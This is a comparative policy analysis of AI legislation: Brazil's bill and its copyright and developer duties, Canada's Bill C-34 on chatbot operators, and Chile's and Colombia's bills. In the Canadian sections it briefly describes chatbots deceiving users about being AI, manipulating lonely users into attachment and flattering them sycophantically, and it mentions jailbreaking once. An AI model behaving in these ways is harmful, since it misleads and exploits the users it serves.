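Artists and publishers have mostly replied on grounds of fairness. About 40 associations of content creators joined the Responsible AI Front to ask for disclosure, payment and a right to refuse, according to Congresso em Foco. The International Publishers Association's *Brazilian publishers underline value of publishing to AI at Chamber of Deputies* reports that the president of the publishers' union SNEL told deputies that AI systems need high-quality material, which comes from human work. Letting platforms use it without a licence, the president said, was "a huge risk for the Brazilian cultural sector". This is a good argument for payment, but it does not address where companies would train their models.

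In response to the economic argument, the copyright office says that dropping the section would hurt AI companies. Under existing law, it says, training without permission may infringe copyright six or more times for each work, and companies would face expensive lawsuits with unpredictable results. The office has an interest in the outcome, and The Rio Times notes that Brazil's Superior Court has interpreted copyright exceptions flexibly. Still, deleting the section would not make training on protected works lawful. Copyright owners would keep their existing rights, but companies would not have to make the disclosures that would help owners discover infringement.

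### What the Chamber discussed in 2026

The main copyright proposal in the Chamber in 2026 was to delete all or part of the section. Gandelman reported on 8 July that deputies were discussing this, and asked the lawyers' institute to examine the threat to authors' rights. According to the music site Interspace Music, which cites an Agência Brasil report of 9 August, the president of the journalists' federation Fenaj blamed lobbying by large technology companies. She said they wanted to remove everything on copyright.

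Neither account identifies the articles that would remain after a partial deletion. In June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had still not presented a report when Congress held a hearing on 3 August, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, so participants had no Chamber text to comment on. Specialists and government representatives at the hearing called for a law that protected journalism and copyright without preventing innovation, as reported in Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

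Ribeiro, the rapporteur, asked for priority for a bill to encourage data centres but ruled out putting the tax incentives in the AI bill, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. That keeps the incentives formally separate from the copyright rules, though negotiators could still trade one for the other.

The Senate had already considered both of the industry's preferred solutions. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed removing copyright from the bill because the subject was too complex for a general AI law. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment giving developers a much broader exception for text and data mining. Gomes adjusted the section using parts of Rogério's amendment and several others, but rejected the broader exception.

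### Compared with the safety duties

As written, the bill's copyright duties are stronger than most of the safety duties it places on the same companies. A developer can avoid the record-keeping required by article 30 by judging that its model poses no systemic risk, but it can't use a self-assessment to avoid paying under article 65.

The copyright duties would also be enforced differently from the safety duties. Copyright owners have a financial reason to look for violations themselves, and collecting societies can negotiate on behalf of thousands of them. An owner who chooses to negotiate directly can also claim payment without waiting for regulations. Nobody has a comparable financial interest in checking whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities, so the ANPD would have to discover for itself that a safety record was missing or inadequate.

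Article 65 would require payment to reflect a company's size, which makes it one of the few provisions in the bill that would place a heavier burden on the largest developers. But the amount does not depend on how dangerous a model is. A developer that licensed every book in its training data would fully comply with the copyright section, even if its model could help someone break into a hospital's network.

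## How Brazil's provisions changed and where they stand

The June 2024 draft of Brazil's AI bill would have required every developer of a general-purpose model to show through tests that it had reduced the model's foreseeable risks. In the version the Senate voted on that December, only developers of systems with systemic risk would have had a similar duty, and they would only have had to document the tests they had carried out.

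### From one clause to a full section

Pacheco's bill of May 2023 largely reused a draft by a commission of jurists that the Senate's president had set up in 2022. The bill's only clause on general-purpose AI concerned the purposes a provider had to list in its risk assessment. Gomes, the rapporteur of the Senate's temporary committee, published a preliminary replacement on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), an early comment on the replacement finished on 8 May, covers only a few issues because the deadline was short.

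The report that followed in June, Gomes's *Parecer* (2024), contained a section on general-purpose and generative AI. Gomes presented the general-purpose rules as one of several innovations that would align the bill with the international context. Before putting a general-purpose model on the market or into service, its developer had to:

- demonstrate, through tests and analyses and with the help of independent experts, that it had identified, reduced and mitigated foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information and the democratic process;
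- document the risks it could not mitigate, and the model's environmental and social impacts;
- use only lawfully collected and processed data;
- design the system for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity;
- follow applicable standards for saving energy and resources;
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model;
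- set up a quality management system.

Interpretability is roughly how well people can understand why a system produces an output, and corrigibility is how readily they can correct the system. Much of this list, including the unusual word "corrigibility", closely follows the rules for foundation models that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. EU negotiators replaced those rules before the AI Act became law, so the Brazilian text of June 2024 was stricter in some respects than the European law it was meant to match.

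Like Canada's section 7, the June text did not divide general-purpose models into tiers. The regulator could simplify the obligations according to risk, but until it did, they applied to everyone.

Gomes also added the duty to put an identifier in synthetic content, at the request of Senator Vanderlan Cardoso. His next version, presented on 4 July, kept the section on general-purpose AI. The lawyers' institute IAB reviewed that version, called the bill extremely complex and argued that the law should regulate how people use the technology.

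### What the Senate narrowed

| Point | June 2024 text | Text passed in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main pre-release duties | Every developer of a general-purpose model | Only developers of general-purpose or generative systems with systemic risk |
| Free, non-commercial release | Covered | Outside these duties |
| Tests | Must demonstrate that the developer reduced the risks | The developer must document them |
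| Independent experts | Must take part | No requirement |
| Corrigibility, cybersecurity and similar qualities | The developer must design for appropriate levels | No equivalent in the list |
| Quality management system | Required | No requirement |
| Model description and public summary of training data | Not in the list | Required |
| Lighter regime for open formats | Not available for general-purpose or generative AI | Available unless high-risk |

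The most important change since the June text was the addition of the systemic-risk condition. The condition, the model description and the data summary all resemble parts of the final EU AI Act, so the drafters may simply have switched to it from an older European template. It is unclear who asked for the condition. Gomes did not mention it when presenting a softer version of the bill to the committee on 28 November.

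The Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the official record of that meeting, names the senators responsible for several other changes. By then the committee had worked for 470 days and received 149 amendments.

Senator Mara Gabrilli's amendment led Gomes to make the preliminary risk assessment voluntary, except for developers of general-purpose and generative AI.

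Amendments by Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira widened the research exemption. In June, it had covered only work whose purpose remained exclusively scientific research and development, so a company training a model it planned to sell would have had trouble using it. Such a company could clearly use the amended exemption.

Gomes also accepted a proposal by Izalci Lucas to remove large scale from the criteria that regulators would use to identify new high-risk systems. Gomes said the criterion could create a heavy regulatory burden because most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data. But the June criterion concerned large-scale use, measured by the number of people affected, the geographical reach, and the duration and frequency of use. Unless a later version had changed the criterion, Gomes's explanation did not fit it. A chatbot with tens of millions of Brazilian users would have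 met the June criterion regardless of how its developer had trained it.

Removing the criterion affects general-purpose developers because they must consider the high-risk criteria in their own compulsory assessment. They now have one less reason to conclude that a very popular assistant needs stricter treatment.

One rejected proposal would have added measures for "interactive" AI systems. Gomes said specific legislation could deal with them later. Canada is now attempting something similar for chatbots in Bill C-34.

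Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, researchers writing in Brasil de Fato, blamed the softer text on pressure from technology companies and the national industry confederation, and on a change of position within the government. They objected particularly to the new cases that could qualify for simplified obligations. They also reported that an attempt to stop regulators from adding to the list of high-risk systems had failed. The power to add to the list also matters for general-purpose AI, because new uses keep appearing after a model's release.

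### The deleted Article 31

The version that Gomes submitted on 3 December still contained Article 31, which required developers of any generative system to mitigate foreseeable risks before commercial release. The article appears to come from the first item on the June list, which used much of the same language. That item had combined a duty to mitigate risks with a duty to demonstrate the result through tests. By December, the testing duty had become a requirement in Article 30 to document tests, and most of the list of risks had moved to Article 31. Article 31 omitted the June item's references to independent experts, disinformation and hate speech, and added the references to freedom of expression and access to information. It was therefore already weaker than the June item, although it covered generative systems that the June item had not, such as single-purpose image generators.

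Gomes removed the provision as part of an agreement between the government and the opposition. The agreement allowed the committee to approve the bill on 5 December without recording individual votes. According to Brasil de Fato, the opposition leader, Marcos Rogério, feared that the passages on the integrity of information would harm freedom of expression. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, called the provision somewhat confused and said the principle survived without it.

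Rogério's concern had some basis, because a developer told to protect the "integrity of information" might have trained its model to refuse lawful but disputed political claims, especially if a regulator had views about which claims were accurate. But Article 31 also listed freedom of expression among the things to protect, and some of the risks it named, such as those to the environment, were unrelated to disinformation. Gomes could have addressed the objection by deleting only the words on the integrity of information. Instead, the bill lost its only explicit requirement that developers of generative AI in general mitigate foreseeable risks before release.

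The same agreement removed a second passage, which had set a criterion for classifying systems as high-risk based on risks to the integrity of information, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. As with the criterion on scale, this change narrows what a general-purpose developer has to consider in its assessment.

The surviving provisions were less specific: a mention of the integrity of information among the law's foundations, the record-keeping in article 30 and the duty to curb prohibited uses. A developer of a voice generator without systemic risk would have no express duty to address risks such as telephone fraud.

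The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December without restoring Article 31. Brasil de Fato (2024) counted nearly 200 amendments in all before the vote, but amendment numbers in the Senado Federal's procedural record go up to at least 244.

### Two years in the Chamber

The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on 20 May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee had ten plenary sessions in which to give its opinion, according to the company Brownpipe, but its *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set a much longer timetable, with hearings from June to September, then a report, a debate and a vote. The committee was still holding seminars on 24 November, when it met in Fortaleza, according to the *Informação Técnica* by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants.

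The government's complementary bill of December 2025 deals with the regulator's position and leaves model developers' duties unchanged. The June 2024 text let the government choose a coordinating authority, and by November the Senate's text named the ANPD. The complementary bill would formally give the ANPD that role and establish the national system of AI regulators. The government presumably sent a separate bill because, under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws on how federal agencies are organised. If Congress passed only the main bill, a developer could perhaps challenge the ANPD's authority to reclassify its system or order an impact assessment.

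In 2026 the Chamber missed a series of dates:

- **19 May:** Ribeiro was due to deliver the final opinion, according to TozziniFreire, with a plenary vote to follow on 27 May.
- **9 June:** Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted the committee to vote by this date and the full Chamber by the end of the month, as reported in PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On the day itself, Motta ruled out a vote that week.
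- **After the October election:** by mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until then, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

Lins reported that Motta blamed the unfinished report, the need for talks with the Senate and a blocked voting agenda. Overdue urgent bills block the agenda by preventing deputies from voting on most others.

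The rapporteur also has to deal with the 37 proposals attached to the bill by October. In Brazil, attached bills move through Congress together, and the rapporteur can take provisions from any of them. Gomes did this in the Senate, combining parts of several bills in the June 2024 text and recommending that the Senate treat the others as superseded. An attached bill could therefore add rules for chatbots or frontier models even if it never passed separately.

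Ribeiro, the rapporteur, has said little about what the Chamber's version will require of developers. In Lisbon in June, he argued for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests rules that can change with the technology, which might mean fewer duties in the statute and more in regulations, but there is no text yet to confirm this. In late August the special committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion, with no date for a vote, and the bill remained stalled on 23 November. Developers can therefore still work out their likely duties only from the Senate's version.

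The Chamber did pass a competition bill, as Vilanova (2026) reported on 3 December in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, but that bill does not change this. It is meant to stop large platforms from favouring their own products, so it might matter to a company that builds its own assistant into a search engine. It does not deal with how a developer tests or documents a model.

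The election may matter more. According to *Relator quer votar regulamentação das big techs ainda neste ano* (Grandi, 2026), the Congress that takes office in 2027 will have an opposition majority. The opposition asked for Article 31 to be removed, so the new Congress seems unlikely to restore it in the same form. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate survives the change of legislature, but a temporary committee does not. If deputies do not vote before then, the Chamber will probably have to form a new committee and choose a rapporteur again.

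### If the Chamber changes the text

If the Chamber approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes directly to the president to sign or veto. If the Chamber rejects it, Congress shelves the bill. If the Chamber makes any substantive amendment, the bill returns to the Senate, as Gomes already expected when he presented the softer text in November 2024.

The Senate can then accept or reject the Chamber's changes, but it cannot write new ones. If the Chamber replaces the whole bill, the Senate treats the replacement as a series of amendments and can decide on them article by article. For example, if deputies restored Article 31 without the words on the integrity of information, senators could accept that article or keep their own version of the bill, which does not contain the article's duty, but they could not write a third version at that stage. If deputies deleted Article 30, the Senate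 could reinstate it. This gives Motta a practical reason to seek an agreement before the Chamber votes.

The president could then veto all or part of the bill, and Congress could override the veto. A partial veto must remove a complete article, paragraph, item or sub-item. The president could therefore remove the duty to publish a summary of training data, but could not extend article 30 to every general-purpose developer by deleting the words "with systemic risk".

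## What Canada's 2026 bill requires of chatbot operators

Canada's Bill C-34 would regulate OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that run chatbots for the public, but it would not give them any duties when they train a model. Nearly all the duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever runs a regulated service. In the text that the House of Commons published in June 2026, the word "developer" appears only in the definition of a chatbot service.

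The bill deals mainly with social media. It is the government's third attempt at a law on online harms, after a failed consultation in 2021 and Bill C-63, which lapsed before the 2025 election, as Geist recounts in *Everything All At Once* (2026). The case for including chatbots drew on a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Owen and Hayes' *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), a memo to two federal ministers, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, months before the attack, and employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police.

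### When a chatbot becomes regulated

The main duties apply only to chatbots that reach a user threshold and to smaller ones that cabinet designates. Cabinet sets the threshold and decides how to count users. Counting accounts, monthly visitors or everyone who encounters a company's chatbot inside another product would produce very different totals.

The bill covers a smaller chatbot if it poses any significant risk of harm to people in Canada. The test for small social media services is narrower and depends only on whether harmful content is likely to be accessible on them. A companion app that made its users dependent on it could therefore be covered even if it never produced any of the content the bill lists as harmful.

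### The duty to act responsibly

The bill's central obligation, which MediaPolicy.ca describes as a duty of care, is to act responsibly. For chatbot operators, the bill defines this as complying with nine specific sections and with any order to give researchers data. An operator that did so would meet the obligation even if its chatbot hurt someone in a way those sections do not cover, so the obligation is less open-ended than the term "duty of care" suggests.

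Under section 49, the operator must take "adequate" measures to make its chatbot less likely to produce harmful content. The bill lists seven kinds:

- intimate images shared without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones
- content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor
- content that induces a child to self-harm
- content used to bully a child
- content that foments hatred
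- content that incites violence
- terrorist or violent extremist content

The same list applies to social media, and parts of it fit chatbots badly. Content counts as bullying only if one can reasonably suspect that its purpose is to threaten, intimidate or humiliate the child, and it is hard to attribute such a purpose to a chatbot that insults a teenager. The terrorism category fits better because it includes giving people training or expertise to carry out an attack.

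Section 53 deals with how the chatbot behaves. The operator needs adequate measures against four types of behaviour:

- pretending to be human, or otherwise deceiving users about being an AI system
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on
- using manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may lead the user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality
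- encouraging self-harm, suicide or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone

The last item protects adults as well, whereas the self-harm category in the content list covers only children.

The bill gives little guidance on what "adequate" means for a chatbot. For social media, the regulator must consider whether the measures work and whether they discriminate, along with how large the service is and what its operator has the money and technical skill to do. Social media operators also need not limit users' expression unreasonably or disproportionately. The chatbot sections contain neither provision, and arcanistzed asks for clearer criteria in both section 49 and section 53. Under the current draft, a small operator could not cite its limited resources, and an operator unsure how strictly to filter lawful but unpleasant material would have good reason to filter too much.

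### Suicide, self-harm and violence

Section 51, the most concrete of the chatbot duties, applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human. A single phone number at the bottom of the screen would probably not be enough, since the line might be closed or meant for a different kind of crisis.

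The operator will have to decide what counts as expressing an intention. A suicidal user may claim to be writing a novel, but strict software will also interrupt many novelists who ask for help with a character's suicide note. The section does not prevent the conversation from resuming afterwards, so a false alarm may only annoy the user.

A user who threatens other people also gets a referral to a crisis service. The bill does not require the operator to call the police, but the regulator must issue guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), after consulting the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner. Operators must report their criteria for notifying police and how often they have done so. Within three years, the minister must begin a review of the Act, and the review's report must recommend whether to make notification compulsory. In a case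 like Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI would have had official guidelines to consult, but it could still have decided not to call the police.

Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and heavy penalties will push companies to monitor conversations and report more of them to the police. The concern about monitoring is fair because, although the bill exempts operators from searching proactively for harmful content, a chatbot cannot respond to a suicidal message unless software checks for one. The concern about police reports is weaker, because the bill sets no penalty for failing to follow the notification guidelines. Still, after Tumbler Ridge, companies may well report too much. The Charter Statement that the justice minister tabled in the House of Commons on 19 October lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable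 search among the rights the bill may affect.

### Children

Every regulated service must include the design features that the regulations prescribe for protecting children. These may include special accounts for children and parental controls. This requirement has no effect until the regulations exist.

An operator must also check or estimate users' ages if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its service provides access to pornography. The bill defines pornography as a visual representation, so this requirement would apply to a companion chatbot that generates sexual pictures but not to one that only writes sexual stories.

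The bill's best-known measure, a minimum age of 16 for accounts, applies only to social media. A 12-year-old could therefore open an account with a companion chatbot unless the design regulations prevented it. The operator would still need measures against content that induces children to harm themselves. If it did not know which users were children, it would have to estimate users' ages or apply the same safeguards to everyone.

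### Risk assessment and access to data

The operator must submit a digital safety plan to the regulator and publish a version of it. In the plan, the operator assesses the risk that its chatbot will communicate harmful content or engage in the listed behaviour. The operator also describes its safeguards, how well it thinks they work, the indicators it used to judge this, and the staff and other resources it devotes to them.

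Chatbot operators do not have to wait for approval of the plan, and no outside assessor checks it. Canada's 2023 amendments to AIDA would have required a third-party assessment before a general-purpose system was first released.

The provision on research is the most likely to reveal something about a model. The plan must summarize the findings of any research that the operator conducted or commissioned on harmful content, harmful behaviour or risky design features. This includes behaviour outside the list in section 53 if it poses a risk of "significant psychological or physical harm", a phrase that cabinet may define. An operator could avoid this requirement by not doing the research. But if OpenAI studied whether long conversations made ChatGPT's users more delusional, it would probably have to report the results. The public might not see the results, because the published version may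 omit trade secrets and confidential technical information.

Organizations whose main purpose is research or education can apply for accreditation and then ask the regulator to order an operator to share data. They can request only data listed in an inventory attached to the plan, and the inventory excludes the content of users' conversations with the chatbot. A university could perhaps use this procedure to obtain the results of an operator's safety tests.

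### The Digital Safety Commission

The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission of three to five full-time members appointed by cabinet. The Commission could summon witnesses and hold hearings. Its inspectors could enter premises or computer systems with a warrant, including remotely. If the Commission had reasonable grounds to believe that an operator was breaking the law, it could order the operator to take "any measure" needed to comply, which might include switching off a feature. It could impose financial penalties.

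The Commission has no express power to test a model, although the commissioner under the 2023 amendments would have had that power. Its staff could talk to a public chatbot, but they could examine an unreleased model only if it was relevant to a service already in operation.

Anyone in Canada may send the Commission information about a chatbot's harmful behaviour or an operator's safeguards. An operator's employees can ask the Commission to keep their identities confidential. Read literally, these provisions would not cover an engineer in San Francisco, because the right to submit information belongs to a "person in Canada". The bill also does not forbid employers from dismissing someone for contacting the Commission.

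Under a transitional rule, the chairperson alone would constitute the Commission until the chairperson and at least two other members are in office. During that time, the chairperson could use all the Commission's powers, including the power to make regulations. Proposed regulations would still have to be published and opened for comment.

### What the bill leaves for later

| Matter | Who decides | What the bill already fixes |
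|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots have the main duties | Cabinet | There must be a user threshold or a designation based on risk |
| Which single-purpose systems are exempt | Cabinet | The system must serve that purpose exclusively |
| Design features for children | Commission | Operators must include them once they exist |
| Specific measures on content, crises and behaviour | Commission | The general duties in sections 49, 51 and 53 |
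| Further types of harmful behaviour | Commission | The first four types |
| When operators submit safety plans, and for what period | Commission | Most of the contents |
| Conditions for researchers' access | Commission | Accreditation, and no access to conversations through the inventory |
| Charges to pay for the Commission | Cabinet | Operators may have to cover all or part of its costs |
| When the Act takes effect | Cabinet | Different provisions may start on different days |

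The duties on harmful content, crises and behaviour would apply once cabinet had set the threshold and brought the chatbot sections into force, but the duty on children's design features would not apply until the Commission had also made regulations.

### A companion chatbot on a foreign model

Suppose a start-up in Halifax sells a companion app. It pays an American developer for access to a language model, writes instructions that give the companion a warm personality, and stores past conversations so the companion can refer to them. The start-up is the operator because the public talks to the companion through the start-up's app.

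While the app has few users and cabinet has not designated it, the start-up's main obligation is to give the Commission information about its user numbers on request. If the app becomes a regulated service, responsibility divides as follows.

| Event | The start-up | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| A user writes that she wants to die | Must have measures that interrupt the chat and direct her to a crisis service | No duty |
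| The companion pleads with a lonely user not to log off | Must have adequate measures against manipulation | No duty, even if the tendency comes from the model's training |
| After a model update, the companion starts claiming to be human | Must have adequate measures against this | No duty to warn the start-up about the update |
| An inspector demands the model's test results | Must provide any it has | Must provide any it has |

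The start-up can handle the first event fairly well without the developer's help by running a separate program that checks each message before the model sees it. Manipulation is harder to handle because the pleading may come from the start-up's instructions, especially if they tell the companion to keep people talking, or from the way the developer trained the model. The start-up can rewrite the instructions, test the companion again or switch suppliers, but it cannot retrain a model it reaches only through a programming interface.

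The start-up could defend itself against an alleged violation by proving due diligence to the Commission. Records of its tests and a quick response to complaints would help. The Commission would also have to consider the start-up's ability to pay when setting a penalty. The start-up would have to rely on its contract to get information from the developer, whereas Brazil's bill would require the developer to cooperate with companies building on its model.

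The last row of the table is the exception. An inspector can demand documents from any person who has them if the inspector considers them necessary for checking compliance, and refusal is an offence. As written, this power covers a model supplier, but it only obliges the supplier to hand over information, not to test or fix anything.

The developer would have the full set of duties for any regulated chatbot it ran itself. Changes it made to the model for that chatbot might also improve the version it sold to the start-up, but the start-up might not get the filters built around the developer's own chatbot.

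The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* argues, in discussing social media algorithms, that digital services should be responsible for the risks of their systems because they design them. The same reasoning applies equally well to OpenAI and ChatGPT. In the Halifax case, however, another company designed the most important part of the system, so the reasoning would support giving that company some duties too.

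The bill does not create a right to sue either company, so users and their families would still depend on ordinary civil law. Kristie Carrier, who is suing OpenAI after her daughter's death by suicide, called the bill long overdue, according to CP24's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026).

### Objections and the government's answers

The law professor Michael Geist has repeatedly criticized how much the bill leaves open. In March, before the government introduced it, Geist (2026) recommended starting with a transparency law that would make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. The digital safety plan does much of this. After reading the bill in June, Geist (2026) found its chatbot rules consistent with emerging standards but objected that it was unclear whom they covered.

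On 1 December, Geist told the Commons heritage committee that the duty to act responsibly was a strong foundation. But Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. In Canadian Lawyer's *Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids*, the internet lawyer Maanit Zemel called the bill "fragments of a plan to maybe do something in the future".

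The government says a specialist regulator should work out the details. *Regulator First, Rules Later* (Geist, 2026) reports that when an opposition member asked Marc Miller, the culture minister, what a social media service must do to avoid the age limit, he replied that a regulator could put together "precisely these guidelines". Miller also said the committee might settle some of them. Another government member said that addressing every issue in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, which Geist finds implausible.

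The government has a reasonable case for leaving chatbots' technical measures to regulations, since a statute that specified particular filters would soon be out of date. But this does not explain why the bill lacks criteria for adequate chatbot safeguards. The social media sections set out such criteria in a few lines, and the committee could copy most of them.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance & Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step and said its effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out, according to The Canadian Press. His group had praised the open-ended regulatory powers in the 2023 amendments, so he seems to worry more that regulators might use their discretion badly than that they will have it.

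Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, told the news agency that Ottawa would need to go further on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Sycophancy can arise in training, when developers reward a model for answers that people like. Section 53 covers it only where it becomes either manipulation that fosters an unhealthy attachment or encouragement of self-harm or violence. The section might not cover a chatbot that praised a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medication.

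The Commission could add sycophancy to the list of harmful behaviours without returning to Parliament, which is one advantage of the discretion that Geist criticizes. It would have to distinguish harmful agreement from ordinary politeness. The duty would fall on operators, although the model's developer can do more than they can to reduce sycophancy, through training. OpenAI could retrain its model to comply, while the Halifax start-up could mostly only instruct its companion to disagree more often.

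Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, asked the committee for a more limited change. According to MediaPolicy.ca, she wants the bill itself to list subjects that every safety plan must cover, including addictive design and the software that recommends content. Her proposal concerns social media, but a requirement to address addictive design would suit companion chatbots just as well.

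### Progress through Parliament

Second-reading debate, which covers the bill's general principles, began on 21 October. By 5 November the bill was before the heritage committee, where it remained on 5 December. MediaPolicy.ca reported that Miller repeatedly told the committee he was open to amendments but missed an opportunity to say whether he would accept Laidlaw's.

After the committee amends the bill, it must pass report stage and third reading in the Commons and then pass the Senate. Cabinet would still have to bring the Act into force and set the user threshold. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, written before the debates began, expected the changes to be several years away even if Parliament acted quickly.

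## Whether other Latin American bills place duties on model developers

Chile has probably come furthest among the Spanish-speaking countries still working on a general AI law. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced a bill in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies passed a shorter version in 2025. On 4 December 2026 the government of José Antonio Kast, Boric's successor, asked the Senate to replace the text. The first two versions sort AI by the risk of its uses and have no separate class for general-purpose models. But both contain wording that could place duties on a developer regardless of how its customers use the model.

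Chile is not representative of the region. Peru and El Salvador already have AI laws, while Mexico and Argentina had no general AI law at the end of 2025.

Colombia's bill, like Chile's, came from the government. A committee report, the Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate* (2025), recommended it for a first debate on 4 December 2025. The bill's title refers to "ethical, responsible, competitive and innovative" AI development, which is compatible with almost any set of duties. Under Colombia's constitution, a bill lapses if it has no first debate by the end of the legislative year, so this one needed its debate by June 2026.

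### Two versions of Chile's bill

The Chilean government's original bill had 31 permanent articles (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), and the Chamber's version has 18. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critique for the public policy centre of the Catholic University of Chile, reprints articles 1, 3(16) and 6 of the Chamber's version. The table shows those three articles alongside the 2024 bill.

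| Question | Government bill, May 2024 | Articles 1, 3(16) and 6 as the Chamber passed them |
|---|---|---|
| Are general-purpose, foundation or generative models a separate category? | No; pre-trained models appear only in the definition of a "technology provider" (art. 3(6)) | No; the four risk classes cover every use (art. 6) |
| Does any duty fall on a developer whatever the use? | Yes, general principles for all operators (art. 4) | Arguably, because "use" includes development (art. 6) |
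| Is there a compute or capability threshold? | No; classes depend on risk (art. 5) | No; classes depend on risk (art. 6) |
| Is there a duty before release? | Yes, for high-risk systems (art. 8), though most research and testing is exempt (art. 2) | Arguably, because "use" includes testing and validation (art. 6) |
| Are weapons, loss of control or other mass harm mentioned? | Only disruption of critical infrastructure, as a "serious incident" (art. 3(18)) | Only disruption of essential services or critical infrastructure, as an "incident" (art. 3(16)) |

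### The 2024 principles

The 2024 bill defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system to put it on the market or into service, whether paid or free. It covers foreign providers if people use the system's output in Chile. A company that trains a model and offers its own chatbot to Chileans is clearly a provider, and therefore one of the "operators" with duties under the bill.

Article 4 requires all operators to follow eight principles, whatever their system's risk class. Under the principle of technical robustness, they must develop and use systems in ways that "minimise foreseeable harm". The systems must also resist attempts by third parties to change how they work for illicit purposes. Jailbreaking a chatbot, by wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training, could fairly be described as such an attempt. Another principle requires whoever puts a system on the market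 to review its long-term effects on society, democracy and the environment.

This requirement is the closest the bill comes to a model-level duty. A developer would have had to consider foreseeable harm even if no customer used its model for hiring or medicine. The requirement is also broader than the main safety duties in Brazil's bill, which depend on a finding of systemic risk.

It is less clear that anyone could have enforced it. Article 4 required no tests or records, set no deadlines, and left the science ministry and the data protection agency to turn its principles into guidance. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia said it preferred broad, simple standards because the technology changes quickly, and left the details to lower-level rules and industry risk management. The data protection agency could have fined companies for breaching the law's obligations, but a developer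 would have argued that "minimise foreseeable harm" is too vague to punish. The principles might have mattered more in the civil courts. The bill allowed people to sue over damage caused through fault, and a judge could have used article 4 to decide what a careful developer would have done.

The bill is less clear about companies that only supply models. It defines a "technology provider" as a provider that works with the deployer to supply software, tools, pre-trained models or data. But the definition of "operator" does not list technology providers, and the government's article-by-article summary gives them no duties of their own. A developer that sells access through an API would probably have counted as an ordinary provider anyway, because the bill defines an AI system as one that takes inputs and infers outputs, and a hosted model does this.

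The bill would mostly have exempted developers that published open weights. Article 2 exempts AI components released under free and open-source licences unless a provider markets them as part of a high-risk system. The bill doesn't define "component", but a model that another firm builds into its product seems to be one. The developer could still have faced a civil claim if the model caused damage.

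### Bans that could have covered a general-purpose model

Two of the bans in the 2024 bill depended partly on what a system does, so they could have applied to systems that nobody built for a harmful purpose. One covered systems that use imperceptible techniques with the "object or direct effect" of inducing people to damage their health. It might have covered a companion chatbot because of the chatbot's effect on users, but a regulator would have had to show that the technique was imperceptible.

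The other ban was very broad, covering AI systems that harm or affect people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, particularly children's. Read literally, it could have outlawed a general image generator because some users make sexual pictures of their classmates with it. Brazil's bill handles the same problem more sensibly by requiring developers to take measures against prohibited uses.

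In the Chamber's version, article 6 bans distributing or marketing a system only if it is "intended for" unacceptable uses. This removes the risk of banning a useful product by accident. But the developer of a general-purpose model can usually say that it intended no such use, and article 6 does not require it to prevent one.

### The duties on high-risk systems

Most of the detailed duties in the 2024 bill were use-based. Suppose a company in Santiago builds a tool on a foreign language model to decide which patients a clinic should see first, and the tool is classed as high-risk. Under article 8, the company would have had to:

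- manage the tool's risks throughout its life, in light of its intended purpose;
- govern the training data in a way that suits the context of use;
- write technical documentation showing that the tool meets the rules;
- build in event logs and human oversight;
- make the tool adequately accurate, robust and secure.

If the tool did not comply, the operator would have had to switch it off, withdraw it or recall it immediately. The clinic, as deployer, would have had to monitor it in use.

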